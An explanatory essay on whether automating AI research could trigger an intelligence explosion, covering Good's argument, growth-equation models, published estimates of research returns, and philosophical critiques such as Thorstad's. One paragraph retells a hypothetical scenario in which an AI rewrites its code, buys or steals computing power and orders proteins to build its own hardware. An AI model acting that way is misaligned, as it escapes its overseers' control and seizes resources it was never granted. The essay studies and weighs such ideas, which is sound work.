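# Is an intelligence explosion realistic, and what follows if transformative AI arrives without one?

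## What is an intelligence explosion, and what would count as transformative AI without one?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical runaway process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones faster still, until years of progress fit into months or less. The idea is about sixty years old, and for most of that time it was discussed mainly by philosophers, futurists and science fiction writers. Now the leading AI companies openly aim to automate their own research. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) urge governments to prepare for one. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic. Many researchers think the idea is wrong. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, describes a field divided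 over whether an intelligence explosion is possible.

Is an intelligence explosion realistic? If it comes late or never, could AI still change the world as much as the industrial revolution did? The second question is easy to skip. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) points out that people argue about whether advanced AI will be a blessing or a catastrophe without first settling whether it will transform society at all.

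The distinction affects what people should prepare for. An intelligence explosion would move faster than ordinary policymaking, so laws, treaties and safety methods would have to be ready beforehand. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that institutions would have no time for long deliberation or slow trial and error. If the transformation were spread over thirty years, governments could replace laws that failed, but they would have to manage a long upheaval rather than get one short period right. People who prepared only for the slower transformation would have no chance to correct that mistake if an explosion came.

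### Good's argument

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, gave the classic argument in a 1965 article. It has four steps:

1. Suppose people build an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
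4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and it would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Writers who repeat the line often drop this condition, though Vinge (1993) quotes it in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Good also thought it more likely than not that the machine would arrive in the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, but his argument does not depend on the date.

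Step 3 follows from the first two almost by definition. The argument depends mainly on the move from step 3 to step 4. "Could design better machines" describes a single act of design, but an "explosion" requires a long series of them, under three conditions that Good did not argue for. First, the act has to repeat, which Good's text only implies, as Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Second, the gains must not dwindle from one machine to the next. Third, each round must be short. If each machine took ten years to build its successor, humans would eventually fall behind, but years of progress would not be compressed into months.

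In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers calls the assumption about gains the "proportionality thesis", the claim that a rise in intelligence always brings a proportionate rise in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He also describes how it might fail. Suppose a 10% gain in intelligence yields only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine still designs a better one, so step 3 always holds, but the machines never get more than about 21% beyond the starting point, which is too little to count as an explosion.

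Even believers in the thesis treat this step as open. Yudkowsky (2013) notes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that many people have since questioned Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines.

### From Good to Bostrom

Good had forerunners, including Turing, who said in a 1951 lecture that he expected thinking machines to "outstrip our feeble powers" before long (Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann talked of an approaching "singularity" in human history, but as Vinge observed, he apparently meant ordinary technological progress.

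Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, tied the word "singularity" to superhuman minds. His 1993 essay describes greater-than-human intelligence driving progress and creating still greater intelligence on ever shorter timescales. Vinge said he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He also thought its arrival was close to unstoppable, because every advance in automation gives such a competitive edge that banning it only ensures someone else will get it first.

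The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set out a related argument about speed in a 1985 article, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a short version in a 1996 essay. Suppose computers double in speed every two years of research, and AI systems running on those computers take over the research. The next doubling takes two years, the one after takes one year, then six months, then three, so infinitely many doublings would fit within four years. Chalmers calls this a "speed explosion" and separates it from Good's idea, because a faster machine is not necessarily smarter. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson argued against Yudkowsky in a long exchange of blog posts about whether a generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly. By 2013 Yudkowsky was framing the problem in terms of returns on investment, meaning how much more thinking power an AI gains when it uses its thinking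 power to improve itself.

Chalmers had by then defended a careful version of Good's argument, setting it out in numbered premises for academic philosophers. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* also defended the argument and brought the idea to a much wider public. According to Fisher and Severini, the book hugely influenced elite opinion about the dangers of AI.

### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly every cognitive task a human can. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. The gap between the two can be enormous. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), places AGI at the level of a median person on most cognitive tasks, but requires a superintelligence to reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten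 years on one problem.

Compute means computing hardware and the processing it supplies for training, experiments and running models. A software intelligence explosion would be driven by better algorithms, data and code alone, so it would need no new chips. Chan and colleagues concentrate on that case. A laboratory can use better software almost at once, whereas new chip factories take years to build.

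Takeoff speed is how quickly AI moves from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. Some writers also use the term for how quickly AI's effects on the world grow, which can be a very different speed.

Recursive self-improvement is AI doing some or all of the work of building better AI, whether or not this leads to runaway progress. Ord uses the term broadly enough to include cases where humans still do nearly all the work or where the gains soon taper off. Others reserve it for full automation. An announcement that recursive self-improvement has begun may therefore mean little more than that engineers are using coding assistants.

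"Intelligence explosion" has several definitions. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the strictest, which requires capabilities to go to infinity in finite time. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* uses a looser definition, in which each round of improvement goes faster than the last and the result is "exponential growth". That is too weak, because exponential growth can proceed at a steady rate. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute (hardware and algorithmic efficiency combined) already grows about tenfold a year, and nobody considers that alone an explosion. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as years of progress in months or less, which is the definition that matters to anyone making plans.

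### Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI

All of these terms describe AI systems or their rate of progress. Holden Karnofsky wanted a term for AI's effect on the world, because he was deciding where the grantmaker Open Philanthropy should spend its money. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution".

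Karnofsky then added a more detailed test, which an AI technology can pass in any of three ways:

- It could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing some other technology that drives such a transition.
- It could do the jobs that made up most full-time employment, or more than half of world wages, in 2016, at roughly the cost of hiring people.
- It could drive the transition itself, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might.

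AI can be transformative without being general. One of Karnofsky's examples is a system that reads the scientific literature, generates hypotheses and designs experiments, and so speeds up science as much as the Scientific Revolution did. It would count as transformative even if it were very bad at most other tasks.

The definition of transformative AI does not require speed either. The industrial revolution took generations, and a change of the same size that took fifty years would meet the definition. The *ETAI White Paper* (2024), from Stanford, credits Karnofsky with a definition that includes the words "over a much shorter time period", which his own definition lacks. Karnofsky did write that AI might transform the economy "possibly quickly", but only as an aside.

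Other readers misjudge how large a change the definition requires. Open Philanthropy later reported that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it, partly because talk of a "4th industrial revolution" sounds so similar. The definition sets a very high bar, a change on the scale of the original industrial revolution. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) distinguishes several levels, both below and above that bar.

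### Three claims that people run together

Arguments about an explosion often slide between three claims:

1. AI helps to build AI.
2. That help speeds up AI progress.
3. The speed-up feeds itself, so that progress keeps accelerating even if nobody adds more researchers or chips.

The first claim, that AI helps build AI, is plainly true. Chan and colleagues cite figures showing that AI systems wrote over 80% of approved code at Anthropic by May 2026. The second, that this speeds up AI progress, is very plausible, though code could pile up while another part of the work limits progress. An explosion also requires the third, that the pace keeps increasing, and a person can consistently accept the first two claims and deny this one. Suppose AI tools double the pace of research at every laboratory, so that ten years of progress take five. If the next tools are better but the remaining problems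 are harder by just as much, the pace stays at double and there is no explosion, even though AI has helped build AI and sped up its progress.

Cunningham and colleagues turn the third claim into a measurable condition. With human labour and training compute held fixed, growth accelerates by itself if a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the flow of further improvements by more than 1%, counting every route through the loop. At exactly 1% growth is steady and exponential, and below 1% it dies away. Their calibration uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many AI tests. To reach the threshold, a one-point rise on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive, and they put the actual figure at around 9% since the launch of coding agents. On that estimate, the first two claims held in September 2026 and the third did not. The estimate is rough,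 and they add that the return has been rising recently, so it could pass the threshold.

The first nuclear reactor shows how much depends on crossing that line. Yudkowsky retells the Chicago experiment of December 1942, in which Enrico Fermi's team gradually pulled a control rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite. Neutrons were already producing more neutrons, but after each pull their level rose and then settled. When the team pulled the rod out another twelve inches, each neutron produced 1.0006 others on average, and the level doubled every two minutes until they shut the pile down. Yudkowsky warns against treating this as proof of anything about AI, but the same arithmetic applies. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a "reproduction number" for AI research. It exceeds 1 when a gain in research ability produces enough further productivity to outweigh the growing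 difficulty of the work, and no particular level of intelligence marks that point.

Even a loop above the line may fall short of an explosion, because it is slow or because it runs out of possible improvements. Cunningham and colleagues note that if a piece of software already uses its chips at 50% efficiency, AI can at most double that, and the result is a "growth spurt". *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) similarly notes that gains over a few generations in experiments with self-improving systems do not establish that the gains will compound.

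### Explosion or none, transformation or none

An intelligence explosion concerns the pace of AI progress and a transformation concerns AI's effects on the world, so either could happen without the other, giving four possible futures.

In the most famous intelligence explosion scenario, described by Yudkowsky, an AI improves both its software and its hardware. It rewrites its own code, buys or steals more computing power, and becomes clever enough to predict the structure of proteins. It then emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, assembles the products into molecular factories, and soon has far better hardware than people can build. Yudkowsky himself says that such stories combine many assumptions. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which is superhuman only in its own narrow field, has since learned to predict protein structures without an intelligence explosion.

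AI could transform the economy without an intelligence explosion by becoming much cheaper. Suppose that the best AI systems stop getting smarter, but the cost of running a given job keeps falling by a factor of four each year as chips and software improve. Genewein and colleagues calculate that a job needing $1 billion of compute today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. A small firm could then pay for research that only the richest companies can afford now. Genewein and colleagues call this "Cognitive Industrialization", by analogy with what machines did to manual work. Whether it would meet Karnofsky's threshold depends on how much of the economy consists of work that AI can already do, because tasks that still need people would become the bottleneck. A transformation without an explosion could also be fast. Hanson once modelled an economy of emulated human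 brains that doubles in size in a matter of months, and Yudkowsky insists that this is a separate thesis from Good's, since no mind in the model is smarter than a human.

Perhaps neither an intelligence explosion nor transformative AI will happen. Vinge imagined hardware progress levelling off because people could not automate the design work. The machines would be very powerful but would never "wake up", and the period would look like both a golden age and the end of progress. Genewein and colleagues allow for a present-day version, in which even AGI turns out to be a "normal technology" that matters about as much as the internet or the smartphone.

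An intelligence explosion could change little outside the laboratory for years. A company's AI systems might get through a decade of AI research in six months and become superb at writing training code and proving theorems, while drug trials, new factories and supply chains still took years. For reasons like these, Chan and colleagues accept that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much. The systems might also be brilliant at only some things. Cunningham and colleagues model a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI keeps getting better at improving algorithms while the skills that the wider economy pays for lag behind. Chalmers argued in 2010 that an ability that does not amplify itself will explode only to the extent that it is correlated with one that does. The gap would probably close eventually, as progress spilled over into other kinds of work. Until then, outsiders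 might not know that anything had happened, because companies use their newest systems internally first.

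## Why might AI research feed on itself, and when would the loop speed up?

People who expect an intelligence explosion start from the unusual fact that the product of AI research can itself do AI research. A better drug does not discover other drugs. Better chips help engineers design chips, as Chan and colleagues point out, but the engineers still do much of the work, so faster chips speed up only part of it. AI could take over more and more of AI research until people have no part in it. Every improvement to the software would then improve the entire research staff.

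Yudkowsky argued from history that an AI's growth should be much steeper than ours. Humanity's gains from farming, science and computers have compounded, but nobody could use them to get larger brains, faster neurons or better mental algorithms. An AI could use its gains to improve its own equivalents of all three. Yudkowsky also set out the opposite view, that in many computing problems each further step takes several times as much work as the last, so millions of John von Neumanns might get only a little more done than one.

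Which view is right depends on how fast the work gets harder compared with how fast the workforce grows. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson tried to estimate both rates in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), one of the most detailed arguments for an explosion from software alone.

### The loop, step by step

The loop begins when AI systems do research work that people used to do. Chan and colleagues argue that AI research might be automated before most other jobs because it happens almost entirely on computers and many of its results are easy to score. They add that AI companies know their own workflows better than anyone else's, and that a company that automated its research would gain a large advantage over its rivals. Partial automation would already help, because people could concentrate on the tasks AI still did badly. The full argument applies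 once AI can replace every remote worker in AI research.

Training a leading AI system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a company that has just finished training can use the same chips to run a great many copies. In 2025 Forethought estimated that the number was probably hundreds of thousands, each producing about ten words a second, and expected it to reach many millions within a few years. Chan and colleagues reach a similar figure with a different method. OpenAI alone has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. In tests on AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives a workforce of 20 million, compared with the thousands of researchers the leading companies employ. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error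 either way.

That estimate assumes that an expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's systems, which may be wrong at first. Forethought acknowledges that the earliest ones might need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people. Forethought argues that costs would soon fall, since software efficiency doubles about every six months. But at that pace, a thousandfold gap would take five years to close, unless the AI systems themselves sped up the progress.

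Then the enlarged workforce improves the software. Forethought roughly estimates that the doubling time might drop from six months to a month or two. Chan and colleagues argue that the effect would be large because AI progress would surely slow dramatically if today's researchers were ten times fewer or slower. This is suggestive, but it does not show that having many more or faster researchers would greatly speed up progress, because adding more of an essential input may help little.

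Finally, better software enlarges the workforce again. More efficient systems each need less computing power, so the same chips can run more of them, and more capable systems do better work. Chan and colleagues estimate that even at their current pace, efficiency gains would multiply a fully automated workforce by 100 within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

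Even so, progress might not keep accelerating, because improvements also get harder to find. Forethought illustrates this with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after takes eighteen, the two researchers need three months, and the four who follow them need four and a half. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing.

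Suppose instead that the second doubling takes only three papers and the third takes four and a half. The first three doublings then take two months, one and a half months, and just over one month. If the pattern continues, infinitely many doublings would in theory fit into eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both versions, but progress speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the one before, and slows down if it takes more.

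### Why software would loop faster than hardware

Returns on research have, if anything, been higher for hardware than for software, so they don't explain why software progresses so quickly. Davidson found that each doubling of cumulative research spending has historically halved the cost of computing about seven times, or about five times for the graphics chips used in AI. Few estimates for software come close to these figures, though Forethought warns that the hardware figures may be too high.

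The difference is the years-long wait for new chips. Yudkowsky's example of the Chicago pile shows how much a delay can matter. The pile's reaction doubled slowly because it relied on the 0.6% of neutrons that emerge late, from the breakdown of fission products. If it had multiplied by the same factor using only the neutrons released immediately, which physicists call "prompt", it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky applies the same word to an AI that can reinvest its gains without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory. Software has delays too, chiefly training runs that last months, but they are much shorter than hardware delays.

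### The growth equation

Most recent work on the loop uses an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress across a whole economy. Ord sets it out in this form:

rate of improvement in A = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

The symbols stand for the following:

- **A** is the quality of AI software, here measured as the amount of research work it gets out of a given amount of computing power.
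- **L** is the amount of research labour.
- **δ** (delta) is a constant for the productivity of each researcher.
- **λ** (lambda) measures how well the work divides among many hands. At 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. At 0.6 they make it only about 1.5 times as fast, because they duplicate each other's work and get in each other's way.
- **β** (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At 0, a fixed staff could improve the software by the same percentage every year for ever. At 0.5, the percentage falls by half by the time the software is four times as good.

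While people do the research, L depends mostly on hiring. Once AI does all of it, L depends on the software too. If C is the computing power available for running AI researchers, then L = C × A, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many researchers on the same chips. Putting C × A in place of L gives:

rate of improvement in A = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

An explosion requires growth to accelerate in percentage terms, so the next step is to divide both sides by A:

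percentage growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ − β)

With the stock of chips fixed, A is the only term on the right-hand side that changes. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves. If they are equal, growth is exponential, and if λ is smaller, growth slows. Researchers call the ratio λ/β the returns to research effort, or r. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. When r is above 1, doubling effort more than doubles the workforce, so the next doubling comes sooner.

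Ord uses r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, which is the exponent on A in the second equation above. His r and the ratio both have a threshold at 1 and always fall on the same side of it, but their values can differ. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, the ratio is 1.2 and Ord's exponent is 1.1. From here on, r means the ratio.

The substitution L = C × A also treats better AI as equivalent to more AI. Ord says the result is really a "labour explosion" and treats it as something like a lower bound, since the AIs doing the research could also work on making themselves smarter. This reasoning only holds once the systems can do the whole job. Ho and Whitfill say that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would probably achieve little.

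### An explosion can start slowly

An r above 1 does not have to mean a sudden change, as a worked example shows. Let β be 0.5, and let the first doubling after full automation take 12 months. Each later doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before.

With λ at 0.6, r is 1.2 and each doubling takes about 0.93 times as long as the last. If the first takes 12 months, the next two take 11.2 and 10.4. The equation fits infinitely many doublings into about 15 years, though a real system would run into some limit first. But progress speeds up slowly at first. After seven and a half years and ten doublings, the software is about a thousand times as efficient, but progress is only twice as fast as it was at the start. It takes more than 13 years to become ten times as fast.

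With λ at 0.3, r is 0.6 and each doubling takes about 1.15 times as long as the last: 12 months, then 13.8, then 15.8. Progress keeps slowing but never stops. After five years, this loop has produced four doublings, while the loop with r at 1.2 has produced nearly six. With noisy data, an observer might struggle for years to tell whether progress is speeding up or slowing down.

The starting pace can matter more than r for a long time. Forethought considers a fizzle in which r is 0.7 but the first doubling takes only a month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the software improves about thirtyfold in a bit under a year. The loop with r at 1.2 and a 12-month first doubling would need more than four years to improve that much, so a fizzle could transform the world sooner than an explosion would.

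### Estimates of r

The growth equation describes human researchers as well as artificial ones, so people can try to estimate r before full automation arrives. If software has been improving at a steady rate, r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. In Forethought's roughest estimate, the typical improvement across many families of computer algorithms was 28% a year on large problems. Judging by employment and degrees in computing, research effort grew by about 7% a year, so r is about 4.

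More careful estimates are lower. The research group Epoch AI put r at 1.4 for computer vision, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a type of logic puzzle. Eth and Davidson thought these figures left a lot out. Including improvements made after the main training run might double r, and so might including entirely new abilities, which efficiency figures mostly miss. That brought their best guess to between 1 and 4. They then cut it to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers' supply of chips had kept growing throughout the period, and an explosion driven by software alone would not have that growth. These corrections are judgements rather than measurements, and the final range spans the threshold. Forethought calls an explosion "at least decently likely" if hardware stayed fixed and people did not prevent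 it, but says nobody can be confident either way.

In November 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill published new estimates in an Epoch AI post, *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*. They used the number of scientific papers in each field as a stand-in for research effort. Their central estimates range from about 1.2 to 1.9 across computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. The estimate for language models is the highest, at 1.89, and its 90% interval, 1.07 to 3.21, is the only one entirely above 1. The interval for reinforcement learning, 0.38 to 2.71, includes values well below and well above 1.

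Ho and Whitfill, themselves among the sharpest critics of these numbers, point out that ideas cross between fields. Designers of language models, for example, took "residual connections", a way of passing information around the layers of a network, from computer vision, but a count of language papers leaves out that work. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second measure, based on OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year, spending on computing about 3.7-fold and software efficiency about threefold. Weighting the inputs by their share of the research budget gives an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold. But this measure leaves out the academic research OpenAI draws on, which has probably grown more slowly, so including it would push r back up.

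The output data are no better. Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of software progress, so they had to assume that the rate was constant, though the arrival of reasoning models may have raised it. The equation is also being used outside the conditions it was designed for. Jones built it for economies in which research effort and productivity grow by a few percent a year, and people now apply it to a workforce that might grow by orders of magnitude in a few years. It sets no limit on how much research can happen in parallel, so with enough researchers it predicts almost unlimited progress almost immediately, even though experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Ho and Whitfill also calculate that a shortage of computing power for experiments could bring all of their estimates below 1.

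Experiments could reveal more than further statistical analysis of the same historical data. A laboratory could randomly assign researchers different computing budgets and measure how much each group improves the software. Such a trial would be expensive and might not show what happens at the scale of the largest training runs, but it would measure the effect of computing budgets on software progress, which researchers cannot isolate from the historical record.

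Even the speed of software progress is in dispute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls tenfold each year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. Many estimates of r assume a threefold fall. Using the tenfold figure in the OpenAI calculation, with everything else unchanged, would raise r from 0.96 to about 2.

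The same post also suggests that estimates of r are too high. Some inventions save more computing power the larger the training run. In one set of experiments, a modern Transformer (the design behind today's language models) was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs thirty times larger. When companies scale up their training runs, such a gain grows without any new discovery, yet the usual method credits all of it to research. A software intelligence explosion would have a fixed stock of chips, so much of that growth would disappear. Better training data may account for a large share of the remaining progress, and nobody knows how far AI researchers could keep improving it. After weighing all this, Epoch AI's writer considered a software intelligence explosion less likely than before, though still possible.

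The most recent estimate of r, from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), is 1.07, just above the threshold of 1, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Most earlier estimates used the efficiency of training AI systems, but Tadepalli focuses on the efficiency of running them, because that determines how many artificial researchers a stock of chips can support. Tadepalli adds a second condition, that AI must take over the remaining human tasks fast enough. Both conditions held in 49% of the simulations.

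Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. His simulations are more useful for showing how much the outcome depends on the speed of efficiency progress. An explosion occurred in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest progress and in none of the fifth with the slowest. Published estimates of that speed differ by a factor of ten, so better data on it would do more than anything else to settle the question.

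### Ten times the pace in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues accept that the evidence is preliminary but argue that it justifies taking an explosion seriously. They identify four obstacles: diminishing returns, scarce compute and data, tasks that resist automation, and slow processes such as training runs. They think diminishing returns would probably not prevent an explosion, because Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r are all above 1. They find the evidence on the other obstacles mixed, indirect or missing. The evidence supports their modest conclusion that a coherent route to an explosion exists and that nothing known so far rules it out.

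Their calculation of what would follow is more dramatic. If r stayed at Ho and Whitfill's central values after full automation and no other obstacle got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. Advances that take a year today would then take about five weeks. That fits the definition of an intelligence explosion, and it is far faster than the worked example above, even though r is only slightly higher. The inputs, from their supplementary material, show why:

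| | Slow explosion | Fizzle | Chan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.40 |
| β | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.01 |
| r | 1.2 | 0.6 | about 1.4 |
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 4.5 months |
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.93 | 1.15 | 0.76 |
| Time until progress is ten times faster | over 13 years | never | about 17 months |

Part of the difference is the starting pace. Chan and colleagues use an estimate that better software already doubles training efficiency every 4.5 months. That is more realistic than a 12-month doubling time, which is at the very bottom of Epoch AI's range. Starting with a 4.5-month doubling time would cut the wait in the slow explosion from 13 years to about five.

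The rest comes from the difference between λ and β, which determines how sharply progress accelerates, while their ratio determines whether it accelerates at all. The difference is 0.1 in the slow explosion and 0.39 for Chan and colleagues. At 0.39, each doubling raises the pace of progress by about 31%, so nine doublings raise it more than tenfold.

This makes the 17-month estimate less certain than the claim that r is above 1. A λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers would make progress more than twice as fast, which Ho and Whitfill consider unrealistic. They say the data are too limited to estimate λ and β separately, and hope only that the ratio is about right. Lowering λ to 1 while keeping r the same would delay the tenfold pace only from 17 months to about 23. An error in r would matter far more. If r were 0.9, which lies within Ho and Whitfill's intervals for computer vision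 and reinforcement learning, progress would slow from the start and never reach the tenfold pace.

These calculations could also understate the speed-up. Chan and colleagues assume that progress starts at today's pace, with no immediate boost from handing the work to millions of artificial researchers. Most estimates of r leave out improvements made after the main training run. And if no number of mediocre researchers can replace one genius, smarter systems would add more to the workforce than the equation allows.

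## Why do philosophers and other critics doubt the thesis?

Published estimates of r, the returns to research effort, fall on both sides of the threshold, so someone who accepts the growth equation could still accept or reject the thesis. Many critics have more basic objections. Some think an explosion would need a kind of growth that almost nothing sustains for long. Others think the idea rests on a mistaken picture of intelligence.

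The philosopher David Thorstad makes the most careful case about growth in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), where he argues that the leading defences of an intelligence explosion do not support the growth they assume. His 2022 working paper of the same title called those growth assumptions "implausible". The published article calls them "undersupported", which is easier to defend because an undersupported claim may still be true. But Thorstad also writes in the published article that the falsity of the hypothesis "should be uncontroversial".

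### The hypothesis Thorstad attacks

Thorstad's "singularity hypothesis" has three parts. The general intelligence of self-improving AI systems grows, the growth accelerates for a sustained period, and the result is a discontinuity in human history in which humanity's fate depends on machines orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more intelligent than people. Proponents themselves have used a similar standard. Chalmers had in mind a machine as far beyond the smartest human as that human is beyond a mouse. The AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel set their minimum at 100 to 1,000 times the human level.

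Under ordinary exponential growth, a thousandfold rise in intelligence would take almost 350 years at 2% a year, and 20 years even if intelligence doubled every two years. Most proponents therefore assume faster, hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage growth rate keeps rising and intelligence reaches infinity at a finite date. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in the first 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level just before month 18, and becomes infinite at month 18.

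Fast growth in the past is poor evidence that it will continue. A 1960 model extrapolated the hyperbolic growth of world population and predicted an infinite number of people by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the population in 2026 is about eight billion.

Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that "general intelligence" is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. His five reasons for doubt concern what happens after that.

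### Who has to prove what

Thorstad begins by placing the burden of proof on proponents. He argues that extraordinary claims, meaning those that are improbable before anyone weighs the particular evidence, require extraordinary evidence. Proponents therefore need strong positive reasons to expect explosive growth, not just arguments that it is physically possible or that nothing rules it out. Until they supply those reasons, he thinks people should give the hypothesis little credence.

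The rule is hard to fault, but it leaves open how improbable the claim was to begin with. One reader, commenting on *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, a forum post about the paper, points out that the world economy has grown roughly hyperbolically over the very long run. On that view, the hypothesis is that an old pattern will roughly continue, which doesn't look extraordinary. The population example is a reason to be wary of this reply, and the world economy has been growing more slowly since the 1960s. Still, how improbable the hypothesis looks at the start depends mostly on what it is compared with. That choice should matter less as people gather direct evidence on how quickly AI research gets harder.

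People who doubt the thesis can still think it deserves attention. Chalmers, replying in 2012 to 26 commentaries on his article, argued that even a 1% chance of a singularity within a century would justify having a hundred or so people think hard about it.

### Good ideas get harder to find

The most important of the five grounds is diminishing returns. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting anything back. The easy fish go first, and the ones that remain are warier and live deeper. He gives three examples:

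- **Drugs.** In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced over forty drugs that American regulators approved. By the 2000s it produced less than one.
- **Crops.** Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, yet growth in yields fell by 15%. Each dollar bought roughly half as much growth.
- **Chips.** Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of eighteen. Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity every two years, survived only because companies spent vastly more on it.

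The drug figures are the hardest to interpret, because regulators also became stricter over those decades. Together, though, the examples are good evidence that research usually gets harder. Thorstad allows that AI researchers might cope better with one cause, the amount a scientist now has to know, but he insists that the main cause lies in the problems, whoever works on them. That seems right, because even better researchers would face harder problems once the easier ones had been solved.

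Progress can speed up even when each advance takes more work than the last, as the chip figures show. Forty-three years of Moore's law is about 21 doublings. If the effort behind each doubling rose eighteenfold over that period, each doubling took only about 14% more work than the one before. If the chips had done the research themselves, each doubling would also have doubled the research staff, while the work needed for the next doubling rose by only 14%. Progress would then have sped up dramatically in a field that economists cite as a prime example of diminishing returns.

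The same forum commenter makes this point in general terms and says Thorstad misses it in one of his blog posts but not in the paper. Thorstad does note that some defenders of an explosion already build diminishing returns into their models.

So the record of other sciences applies to AI only in part. It gives good reason to expect AI research to get harder, but it can't show what happens when a field's product starts doing the research, because that never happened in medicine or farming. It also can't show how fast AI research will get harder. That rate differs enormously between chips and drugs, and an average over unrelated fields is a poor substitute for measurements of AI software itself.

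### Bottlenecks, physics and chess ratings

Thorstad argues that bottlenecks limit how much a process can speed up. If nine tenths of it can speed up without limit and the last tenth can't speed up at all, the whole process can never go more than ten times faster. He expects such bottlenecks because computer scientists have already worked on some basic algorithms for decades, and because mines, factories and power supplies take time to build. These are reasons to expect bottlenecks, not measurements of them. A tenfold limit would rule out hyperbolic growth but would still allow a decade of research to be done in a year.

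The argument from physical limits has a similar weakness. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing in more of them risks overheating the circuit, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Thorstad infers that any route to better AI will eventually meet limits of this kind, which is surely true. But these limits apply to making better chips, and a software intelligence explosion would use the chips that companies already have. Thorstad doesn't estimate how much software can still improve, and that figure would decide the matter.

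Thorstad's last argument is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent in those fifty years, which hardly anyone would claim. He also cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues that covered chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In all five, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly.

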